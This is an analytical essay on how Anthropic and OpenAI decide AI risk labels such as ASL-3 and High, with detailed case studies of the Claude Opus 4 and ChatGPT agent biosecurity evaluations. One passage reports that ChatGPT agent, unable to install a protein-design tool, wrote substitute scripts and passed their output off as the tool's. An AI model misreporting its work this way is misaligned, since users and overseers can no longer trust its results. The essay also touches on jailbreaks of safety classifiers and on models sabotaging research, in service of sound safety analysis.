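# AI risk designations: measured capability or company caution?

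## What a developer's risk label says and how it is decided

A risk label, also called a risk designation, is the level that an AI developer publicly assigns to one of its models under its own safety framework. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has used ASL-2 and ASL-3, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses High and Critical. The labels cover a few dangers, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They usually appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

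In several of the main cases of 2025 and 2026, the company applied a risk label because it could not show that the model wasn't dangerous, or because it had decided beforehand to bring in stronger safeguards. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, so the label was not a measurement like a hurricane's category. A gap between two labels may therefore come from capability, or from caution, incentives and rules about who has to prove what.

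### From a written threshold to a decision

A label begins with a capability threshold, a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation group METR, finds such thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The thresholds that mattered most for the 2025 labels concerned weapons. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has one called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar one, the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

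| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background |
| How much help | Significant | Meaningful, and not available otherwise |
| Help with what | Getting and using CBRN weapons | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
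| Compared with what | Online resources of 2023 | Tools of 2021 |

The two thresholds are similar, but a model could in principle meet one and not the other. Both are also defined in qualitative terms. Anthropic says in one footnote that it is uncertain how to choose a specific threshold, and in another that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice. It keeps a more precise list of worrying capabilities, which it treats as sensitive.

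Testing a threshold like this directly would mean giving the model to people who want to build a weapon, so developers use indirect tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a rough progression of these tests in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). A developer can start with an inexpensive comparison of the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it already considers safe enough. If the new model is stronger, the developer tests whether it can supply the skills that experts believe novices need, but lack, to carry out an attack. The most expensive tests simulate a long stretch of the attack with human participants.

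The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests one such bottleneck, practical troubleshooting in a virology laboratory. Under the scoring described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, an answer counts only if the model picks every correct statement and no false one. The bar was 22.1 percent, the average that SecureBio reports for human experts. Versions of the test differ, so a percentage in one company's card can't be compared directly with one in another's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full test as 279 questions, 172 of which need images, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports results on 350 SecureBio virology questions with an average human score of 40 percent. A high score also doesn't mean that a model has crossed a threshold, because the test covers knowledge and leaves out most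 of what an attacker would have to do. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average, but Anthropic released it at the lower level, ASL-2.

Uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources alone, comes closer to what the thresholds describe. In Anthropic's trial for the Claude 4 models, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. If the unaided group averaged 20 percent and an assisted group 40 percent (invented figures), the uplift would be a factor of two. Even this is a proxy, and Anthropic calls it substantially weaker than the real thing, because writing a plan doesn't require hands-on laboratory skill or finding materials, and takes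 little persistence.

All these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Both companies test variants that rarely refuse, because they assume a determined attacker would get around refusals. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

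Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff write up the evidence in a Capability Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If they go ahead with a release, they share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body the company consults. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

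Test scores inform these decisions but don't determine them. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but reaching one only makes a model a candidate for the label. The decision also reflects what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how far the company trusts its own tests. Anthropic designs its evaluations to give a warning before a model has the dangerous ability. At both companies, decision-makers can therefore judge that a model falls short of the threshold for the label even when its test results have triggered a warning.

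### Capability, safeguards or risk

This process produces a single-word label. Developers have used such labels to mean a finding about capability, a set of safeguards in force, or an overall judgement of risk.

In version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the labels "High" and "Critical" describe what a model can do. A High model could significantly widen existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model could open a route to such harm that has no ready precedent. The required safeguards follow from the label. OpenAI must have them in place before it releases a High model, and already during development for a Critical one.

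ASL-3, by contrast, is a label for safeguards, so strictly speaking a model runs under ASL-3 safeguards and is not itself an ASL-3 model. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines an ASL Standard as a set of technical and operational measures. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* lists the measures the company switched on: classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of weapons-related information, a bounty for people who find ways past them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

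Anthropic is partly responsible for the confusion. According to its policy's change log, "ASL" referred to models as well as safeguards until October 2024. Anthropic also requires the ASL-3 security measures for a model that can automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, a separate threshold called AI R&D-4, so someone who knows only that a model is "at ASL-3" can't tell which ability worried the company.

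Risk depends on what the model can do, but also on who has access, how well the safeguards hold and what help people could get elsewhere. In the beta version of its framework, OpenAI graded models by their "pre-mitigation" risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards. Version 2 applied the terms High and Critical to capability instead and dropped "low" and "medium", so OpenAI ratings from before April 2025 don't measure the same thing as later ones. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some developers list the safeguards that a threshold calls for, while others make a second assessment of the overall risk once the safeguards are in place.

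A model can have a dangerous capability, strong safeguards and little remaining risk at the same time. If one company reports only one of these and another company reports only a different one, their reports do not contradict each other.

### Who has to prove what

Tests seldom show clearly whether a model near a threshold has crossed it, so the label depends heavily on what the developer does when it is unsure. Under a rule-in convention, the developer applies the label only when evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out convention, it applies the label unless evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. A label is precautionary if the developer applies it while stating that it has not established that the model crossed the threshold.

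Rule-in and rule-out conventions can produce different labels across a wide range of scores, as one test in Anthropic's Claude 4 system card shows. In the test, the model uses tools to try to complete a chain of tasks involved in acquiring a virus. Anthropic took a score below 50 percent as ruling the dangerous ability out and a score above 80 percent as ruling it in, and it reserved the range between for further evaluation. If a model scored 65 percent and no further evidence arrived, a company with a rule-out convention would apply the label, while one with a rule-in convention would not.

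Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy explicitly requires the company to rule out dangerous capabilities. A model may stay at ASL-2 only while its capabilities are "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". To show this, Anthropic has to map the likely threats, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the relevant skills, show that well-resourced researchers cannot draw them out, and forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. If it cannot make this case, Anthropic writes, "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". In a footnote, it anticipates a substantial period in which it cannot rule out the danger to its satisfaction even though models are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

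How far is "sufficiently far"? Anthropic attaches no number to it. An earlier version of the policy had a sixfold safety buffer, and the company removed it in October 2024 on the ground that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to say how large a buffer should be. (Anthropic revised the policy again in 2026; version 2.2 is the one behind its first ASL-3 label.)

The same rule applies one level up, so before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic must also show that the model is far enough from the thresholds that would call for ASL-4, such as substantial help to a state weapons programme. An ASL-3 release therefore means that Anthropic has not ruled out the dangers that call for ASL-3 but believes it has ruled out those that call for ASL-4.

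OpenAI's framework is harder to classify. Its Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for "deep dive" research such as expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model. The framework has no equivalent of Anthropic's instruction to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. On paper this looks closer to a rule-in convention, although OpenAI also promises to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In practice the company has gone further than the text requires. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025 while stating that it lacked "definitive evidence" of a crossing, and in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) it wrote that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a coming model, Astra. Google DeepMind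 uses alert thresholds, which are test results set below the level of real concern as an early warning.

There is a respectable case for making developers prove that their models are safe. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that high-risk industries with mature risk management already put the burden of proof on the developer or manufacturer. The difficulty is that one genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but showing that it cannot, or almost never can, takes a long run of failures. To rule out a success rate of 1 percent or more at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs 299 attempts that all fail, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is the first power of 0.99 below 0.05. For a rate of 10 percent or more, 29 failures are enough.

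Few dangerous-capability tests run on that scale, least of all those with human participants. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi generalize this calculation in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* and apply it to published evaluations. They find that several widely cited reports of an absent capability rest on too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

A company that has done little testing will apply the label if its rule is to do so unless danger has been ruled out, but not if its rule is to wait for proof of danger. Part of an apparent difference between models can therefore come from a difference in testing budgets.

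### An illustration with two companies

A small decision model can illustrate the role of caution. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes numbers like those in the model, and neither company's framework describes such a calculation.

Let *p* be the probability, in the company's own view, that the model is above the threshold. Let *h* be the harm that safeguards would avert if it is, and *c* the cost of applying them, in the same units. If the model is below the threshold, the safeguards avert nothing and the company has paid *c* for no benefit. Applying them is worthwhile on average when

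*p* × *h* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*h*.

The ratio *c*/*h* is the cut-off, so two companies that assess the risk identically can label their models differently if safeguards cost them different amounts. Suppose each has tested a model and estimates *p* = 0.3 and an averted harm of 100. The expected benefit of safeguards is then 30 for both. The first company applies the label because its safeguards cost 10, which puts its cut-off at 0.1, while the second does not because its safeguards cost 50, which puts its cut-off at 0.5.

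The cost of safeguards varies. Classifiers take computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and security controls slow engineers down. OpenAI observes that a developer can reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so much of the expense comes only once. If the second company builds its safeguards for one product and the cost for the next falls from 50 to 10, its cut-off drops to 0.1 and the label appears at *p* = 0.3. To outsiders, the company's models seem to have crossed a capability threshold.

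The averted harm *h* also varies with how grave a company thinks an attack would be, how well its safeguards work, and what its rivals offer. Safeguards that are easy to bypass avert little harm, so in this model a company with poor safeguards has less reason to apply them and a higher cut-off. So does a company whose rivals already offer comparable help without safeguards. In their frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI each reserve the right, under certain conditions, to lower their safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without equivalent ones.

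Outsiders can infer little about *p* from a label or its absence, because they do not know the cut-offs. Even someone who knew them could conclude only that *p* is above 0.1 for the first company's labelled model and below 0.5 for the second company's unlabelled one. The labelled model might be at 0.15 and the unlabelled one at 0.45, in which case the unlabelled model would be more likely to be over its threshold.

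The rule-out and rule-in conventions are extreme settings of the same threshold. Suppose a strict rule-out company applies the label unless *p*, the probability that the model is over the line, is below 0.05. Its label is weak evidence, because *p* could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1, but the absence of a label is strong evidence that the model is under the line. Suppose a strict rule-in company applies the label only when *p* is above 0.95. Its label is strong evidence that the model is over the line, but a model without the label could still have a *p* as high as 0.95.

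Even these modest inferences need two cautions. Each company's *p* refers to its own threshold, and the table above shows that the thresholds differ in whom they cover, which weapons they include and which year they use as the baseline. Each *p* is also a belief, so more testing can raise or lower it even if the model doesn't change.

Comparisons between labels from the same company are more reliable, provided the threshold has not changed. In May 2025 Anthropic reported on two models in a single system card and released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Because the same people judged both models at the same time against the same threshold, a reader can fairly infer that Anthropic thought Opus 4 was more likely to be over it. The reader cannot tell from the labels whether Anthropic put the probability for Opus 4 at 0.1 or 0.9.

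## Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3, May 2025

Anthropic first used ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The decision had its origins in the testing of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had released in February under ASL-2 after a harder decision than usual. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* reports that the first results were complicated enough that the team running the tests and the internal team that critiques its work went through several rounds of feedback. The company concluded that Sonnet 3.7 was still far enough from the thresholds, but it saw a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

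After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next most advanced model under the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, gives two reasons. The company wanted to be ready before its policy required the protections, and it expected the first version to have faults and wanted to start fixing them early. Before releasing Opus 4, it ran a bounty programme in which outside researchers tried to get past the new classifiers guarding Sonnet 3.7, a model that didn't need them.

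Under this plan, Opus 4 did not have to reach any particular test score to get the ASL-3 label. Test results could still have led to a higher designation, because Anthropic may not release a model under ASL-3 until it has ruled out the need for ASL-4.

Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4 from various points in its training, including some without safety training. Decision-makers received the highest score any snapshot reached on each test. This is a cautious choice, and it can make a model look stronger than the version released to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two Claude 4 models states that the company had ruled out ASL-4, had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for ASL-3, and was applying ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". In its announcement, Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that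 Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, says, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic felt only that Opus 4 was close enough that it couldn't rule out the danger. This distinction is easy to miss in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article from Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry. The article mentions near the end that Anthropic had not made a definite determination, but its subtitle describes the company as releasing "a model it classified as risky".

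### What the tests found

Anthropic ran most of its biology tests on Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so their results can be compared.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in planning trial | Up to 2.8× acceptable, 5× or more a significant added risk | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virus acquisition, task 1 | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 55% | 83% |
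| Virus acquisition, task 2 | Same | Lower than Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons knowledge | 27 of 33 questions | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| Creative biology | None | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Above | Above, but lower than Sonnet 3.7 | Above, slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7 |

The first three rows suggest a real step up from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. In the planning trial, people with only the internet scored 25 percent on average (± 13), people with Sonnet 4 scored 42 (± 11) and people with Opus 4 scored 63 (± 13). The uplift figures are the ratios of these averages. Every participant made at least one critical error, so none of the plans would have worked.

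An uplift of 2.53 is below 2.8, the level up to which Anthropic considers the risk acceptable. By the stated bar, then, Opus 4 passed. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result "sufficiently close" that it could not rule ASL-3 out, and with groups of eight to ten people that was a sensible reading. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine members, a rough 95 percent range for the uplift from Opus 4 runs from a little under 2 to more than 3.5, which includes the 2.8 line. For Sonnet 4 the same calculation produces a range that ends below 2.8. (If the ± figures are already standard errors, both ranges extend well past it.)

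The uplift figure is also uncertain because it depends on how the trial is graded. When Anthropic first reported the trial for Sonnet 3.7, in February, it put the uplift at about 2.1. Outside participants scored 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it, while Anthropic employees scored 27 and 57 percent. Deloitte later updated its marking scheme, which lowered Sonnet 3.7's uplift to 1.53. That drop of almost 0.6 is about twice the distance between Opus 4 and the 2.8 line.

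The thresholds are also open to question. Anthropic derived them for a trial under real-world conditions, then used them for this written exercise to be conservative. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an independent analysis of the tests that AI companies publish, points out that a fivefold uplift on a baseline of 25 percent would need a score of 125 percent. Unless the scale runs past 100, no model could have reached that upper threshold in this trial. Anthropic lists an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which probably corresponds to the average score of 80 percent that it had set as a sign of ASL-3 capability in the trial of Sonnet 3.7. In that earlier trial, Anthropic interpreted an average below 50 percent as meaning that several key steps were wrong. The group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, between those two levels.

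Opus 4 scored 83 percent on the first virus acquisition task, passing the bar Anthropic had set for ruling ASL-3 *in*. This is the strongest single result suggesting that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but Anthropic did not take it as proof, and had grounds not to. The 83 percent was the best of five attempts, and Opus 4 scored 72 percent on the second task, a result in the range that calls for further evaluation.

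Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days trying to get the models to help with weapons development. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, but made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers also said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. These are opinions with no fixed threshold, but they come from people who had tested earlier models in the same way. They are less independent of the other results than they appear, because Deloitte also marked the planning trial, wrote the weapons knowledge questions and helped design the virus acquisition tasks.

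The other results in the table either point the other way or are inconclusive. Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of the 33 weapons knowledge questions and Sonnet 3.7 on 18, both far below the threshold of 27. Anthropic warns that human marking makes this test unreliable, and its own documents are inconsistent: the February card gives Sonnet 3.7 a score of 17, and the May card gives it 18. Even so, a large gain in knowledge of biological weapons should have produced a higher score for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 3.7, and the results show no such increase.

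On Creative biology, a set of SecureBio questions about engineering harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error. Anthropic uses this test for the ASL-4 threshold, so the similar scores are weaker evidence against a step up in capability than they first appear. They are mildly reassuring about experts inventing new weapons but have little bearing on novices who want to make known ones.

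The Virology Capabilities Test could not distinguish between the models either, and Anthropic considered it saturated. Between February and May, the company had also changed the threshold from consistent expert-level performance in every subfield of virology to only the average expert score, which all three models exceeded.

Opus 4 pulled ahead on long tasks with many steps but barely improved on short questions. Anthropic similarly reports better tool use and better performance on extended work, with a mixed record on dangerous knowledge. This looks more like a general gain in sustained work than a sudden gain in biology. It would still be relevant to CBRN-3, because the company's main worry is a model that guides someone through a long and error-prone process. The evidence for a step up in capability comes from the tests closest to the threshold, but those tests relied on small groups,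 best-of-five scores and personal judgement. None of it covers chemical weapons, for which Anthropic ran no tests of its own, or nuclear and radiological weapons, for which it relies on a US government agency and publishes no results.

Researchers at Epoch AI, outside Anthropic, came to a similar view. They found that the existing tests were not strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the same tests could not exclude the possibility. These judgements can both be right under a rule-out convention, which requires safeguards unless a dangerous capability can be ruled out.

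### Sonnet 4, the same day and a different label

Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and released it under ASL-2, so comparing the two models is the best available check on what the ASL-3 label added. The capability gap between them looks real. Opus 4 was ahead in the planning trial and on both virus acquisition tasks, and Deloitte's experts placed Sonnet 4 close to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. The size of the gap is less certain because Anthropic used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 in the planning trial, which it said was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

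Sonnet 4 did not clear every test either. It scored 55 and 63.5 percent on the virus acquisition tasks, in the same middle range as Opus 4's 72 percent on the second task, where a result rules nothing out. Sonnet 3.7 had also scored in this range, with 69.7 percent on the version of the test that Anthropic used in February, and had stayed at ASL-2. The February and May scores can't be compared directly, because Sonnet 3.7 scored below Sonnet 4 on the May version. A middling score on one test was therefore not enough by itself to trigger ASL-3. Anthropic weighed the results together and decided that Sonnet 4's low uplift and the experts' opinions counted for more.

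Anthropic describes its decision about Sonnet 4 differently in two documents. The system card says the model "remained below" the ASL-3 thresholds of concern, while the report on the safeguards says its improvements "did not approach" them. The system card's wording fits the scores better.

Anthropic also evaluated the two models against different thresholds. Its plan after Sonnet 3.7 covered only its most advanced new model, Opus 4. For Sonnet 4 the company set out to rule out ASL-3, while for Opus 4 it had already decided on ASL-3 safeguards and needed to rule out ASL-4. Two models with identical borderline scores could therefore have received different labels. The scores alone support the conclusion that Opus 4 was more capable than Sonnet 4.

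### The change to the security standard

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which requires it to protect its model weights from theft by groups including criminals, terrorists and its own employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excludes insiders working for a state and "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The previous version had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

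Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 don't depend much on theft by employees. The biological threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method of prompting that reliably defeats a model's protections) than through a stolen copy. The other threshold that calls for ASL-3 security is the automation of AI research, where the company was mainly worried about a model sabotaging work from the inside. Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision" in its log of policy updates.

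Critics thought the exception for insiders could be large. Anthropic had not said how many employees could access systems that process weights, and they might be a sizeable share of its technical staff. Criminal hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so the critics doubted that a company could be well protected against organised crime without being protected against its own insiders. They also asked about the timing. One explanation was that Anthropic's security met the new wording but not the old. If the company had concluded before 14 May that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, it might have been in breach of its own policy for a time.

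No one showed that this had happened, and the critics allowed for innocent explanations. Anthropic might, for example, have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. Outsiders could not tell, because the company's announcement and policy log give no date for its decision about Opus 4's capabilities.

Anthropic's general defence of the activation was that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution" and use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. That is a good answer to the complaint that the company acted without proof, but it does not address the complaint that the higher standard's security requirements had just become less demanding.

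The defence also raises the question of whether Anthropic chose ASL-3 or its policy required it. The report on the safeguards describes a choice, made although the company had "not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required". The system card, however, lists ASL-3 under "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4". If the step was voluntary, the company could hardly have broken its policy by falling short of the old security standard. But Anthropic said that it could not rule the danger out for Opus 4, and the policy's rule-out convention therefore favours the reading that the safeguards were compulsory, even though it was unproven that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

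In 2023 Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete reported that the company had since dropped this commitment. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that the current one contains capability thresholds for ASL-4, though Obsolete noted that the promised warning tests were still missing. Anthropic had recorded the change in the policy's change log in March 2025, replacing the commitment with a promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moves to stronger safeguards.

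The precautionary wording made it hard to judge whether Anthropic had kept its original promise. One commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* could not see how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had, and wondered whether the company had therefore technically kept the promise. When another commenter raised the change to the security standard, the article's author agreed that it was the more significant retreat.

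Because of the amendment, "ASL-3" stood for a somewhat weaker security commitment on 22 May than it would have two weeks earlier. The amendment has no bearing on how capable Opus 4 was.

### No final determination

Anthropic had said it would keep evaluating Opus 4, but it does not appear to have ever reported a final determination. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) still described the activation as a precautionary decision about a danger the company could not confidently rule out. Anthropic's log of policy updates, which runs to May 2026, has no entry on whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, although a February 2026 entry records that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. That same month, Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy and described a "zone of ambiguity" in which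 tests are largely inconclusive.

Better evidence would have to come from laboratory trials. Anthropic had run a small one in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, and saw no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts had thought.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which began a month after the release of Opus 4. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half had only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with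 AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, which was not a significant difference. But the group with AI got further on average and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just under the 2.8-times real-world uplift that Anthropic had called acceptable.

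This is some evidence that the models of mid-2025, including Opus 4, were below the threshold. It doesn't settle the question for Opus 4, because participants could switch between three companies' models and the trial measured success at separate laboratory tasks rather than at building a weapon. The trial also gave novices eight weeks, although Anthropic's threshold allows an attacker up to a year, and its control group had the internet of 2025 rather than the 2023 online resources that the threshold uses for comparison.

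## ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and OpenAI's High biology label, 2025

On 18 June 2025, four weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected coming models to reach its High level in biology. The announcement named no model and gave no date. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. OpenAI had released o3, a reasoning model, in April and placed it below High.

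OpenAI also said it was preparing before it had proof because its biology tests rest on assumptions about how people build weapons, and those assumptions are hard to test. The company considered it unacceptable to wait and see whether an attack happened before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already put early versions of the planned safeguards on o3 and other current models, and used the experience to fix problems in its review process.

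OpenAI applied the label a month later, on 17 July, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks with a web browser and other tools. It wrote that it was doing so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It did not claim that the crossing predicted in June had happened.

The label did change OpenAI's argument for releasing the model. The company could argue that o3 wasn't capable enough to need High safeguards, but for ChatGPT agent it had to argue that the safeguards would work. Because OpenAI had found o3 to be below High, its framework did not require a Safeguards Report, the internal case that a model's protections are good enough. OpenAI wrote one for ChatGPT agent. The agent's safeguards included a fast classifier that picked out exchanges that touched on biology and a second model that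 judged whether the user could safely see the answer.

### ChatGPT agent compared with o3

ChatGPT agent is in the same model family as o3. It combines the earlier products deep research, which runs long web searches and writes reports, and Operator, which clicks and types on web pages. Many of the biology tests used a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI had trained to answer requests that the public version would refuse.

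| Test | Human comparison | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Average 40% | Above the average, but no higher than earlier models |
| Protocol questions, 108 | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Highest score so far, but below both |
| Tacit knowledge | 80th-percentile expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two, like o3 |
| SecureBio's hard virology questions, 15 | At least one expert answered each correctly | Failed them, like o3 |
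| SecureBio's hard literature questions, 10 | None reported | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

ChatGPT agent beat o3 only on the protocol and literature questions, and neither lead is secure. Each protocol question gives the model a published laboratory procedure with a serious error added, along with the failed result, and the model must say how to fix it. In April, OpenAI reported that a version of o3 with web access scored 43 percent on these questions, just above the median expert. OpenAI then did more to remove contamination, where a model can look up an answer instead of working it out, and o3's score fell. ChatGPT agent scored below 42 percent, so o3 would still have led on its April score. The corrected comparison is fairer, but a lead that depends on a change in data cleaning is weak evidence that the newer model is more dangerous.

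SecureBio picked ten literature questions that require a thorough search, for example for a fact that appears in only one publication, and that o3 usually got wrong. A model with a 15 percent chance of answering each question correctly, which matches o3's average, would get four or more right about one time in twenty. Luck is therefore an unlikely but still plausible explanation for ChatGPT agent's score. Because SecureBio chose the questions to test thorough searching, the result doesn't measure ability in biology generally.

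Overall, SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks where searching and combining many sources doesn't help much, and better on tasks where it does. The product apparently changed partway through SecureBio's tests of its knowledge of human pathogens and molecular biology. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and its scores dropped below o3's, which is consistent with the overall finding.

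SecureBio thought better search gave ChatGPT agent some qualitatively new capabilities that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions. Two of its virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found its citations more accurate than those of earlier models, which made obscure publications easier to reach, and they could combine several parts of a project in a single request. The agent also had some of o3's faults. When it could not install a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

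OpenAI separately asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. They judged it close to a subject-matter expert in knowledge and troubleshooting. They found it weaker at tasks that required it to act, partly because of technical glitches, even though the ability to act was the product's main new feature.

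The experts thought ChatGPT agent could substantially help some users, above all graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already have laboratory experience. Someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's errors could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person. But the High threshold concerns novices with basic relevant training, so the ratings are mostly evidence about people more skilled than those it describes, although the experts also worried about a resourceful novice who keeps trying. OpenAI treated help to experts as a separate danger and designed safeguards against it as well.

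### The argument from small gains

OpenAI did not rest the label on any one of these results. It argued from the way that improvements accumulate, roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's earlier models were already on the cusp of the High threshold.
2. ChatGPT agent was better than they were, by an amount that looks minor on its own.
3. A series of minor improvements can carry a model across the threshold.
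4. Tests can't show which improvement does so, and labelling a model too late is worse than labelling it too early.
5. OpenAI therefore has to draw the line somewhere before the evidence is definitive, and it drew it here.

OpenAI explicitly states only the first three steps, but without something like the last two, "small gains add up" doesn't justify a label for this particular model.

By July 2025, OpenAI had been saying for five months that its models were close to the High threshold in biology. In its *deep research system card*, from February, the company rated deep research Medium, the level below High in its old framework, but said several biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. OpenAI repeated the passage almost word for word in its card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini,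 and its Safety Advisory Group determined that neither model reached High. OpenAI did not quantify "the cusp", so outsiders can't tell whether these models were just short of the threshold or some way off.

There is some evidence for the second step, but not much, and most of it concerns literature search. Deep research, which OpenAI rated Medium, had offered long web searches since February. The SecureBio results that OpenAI published compare ChatGPT agent with o3, not with deep research, so part of the improvement may already have been available for several months.

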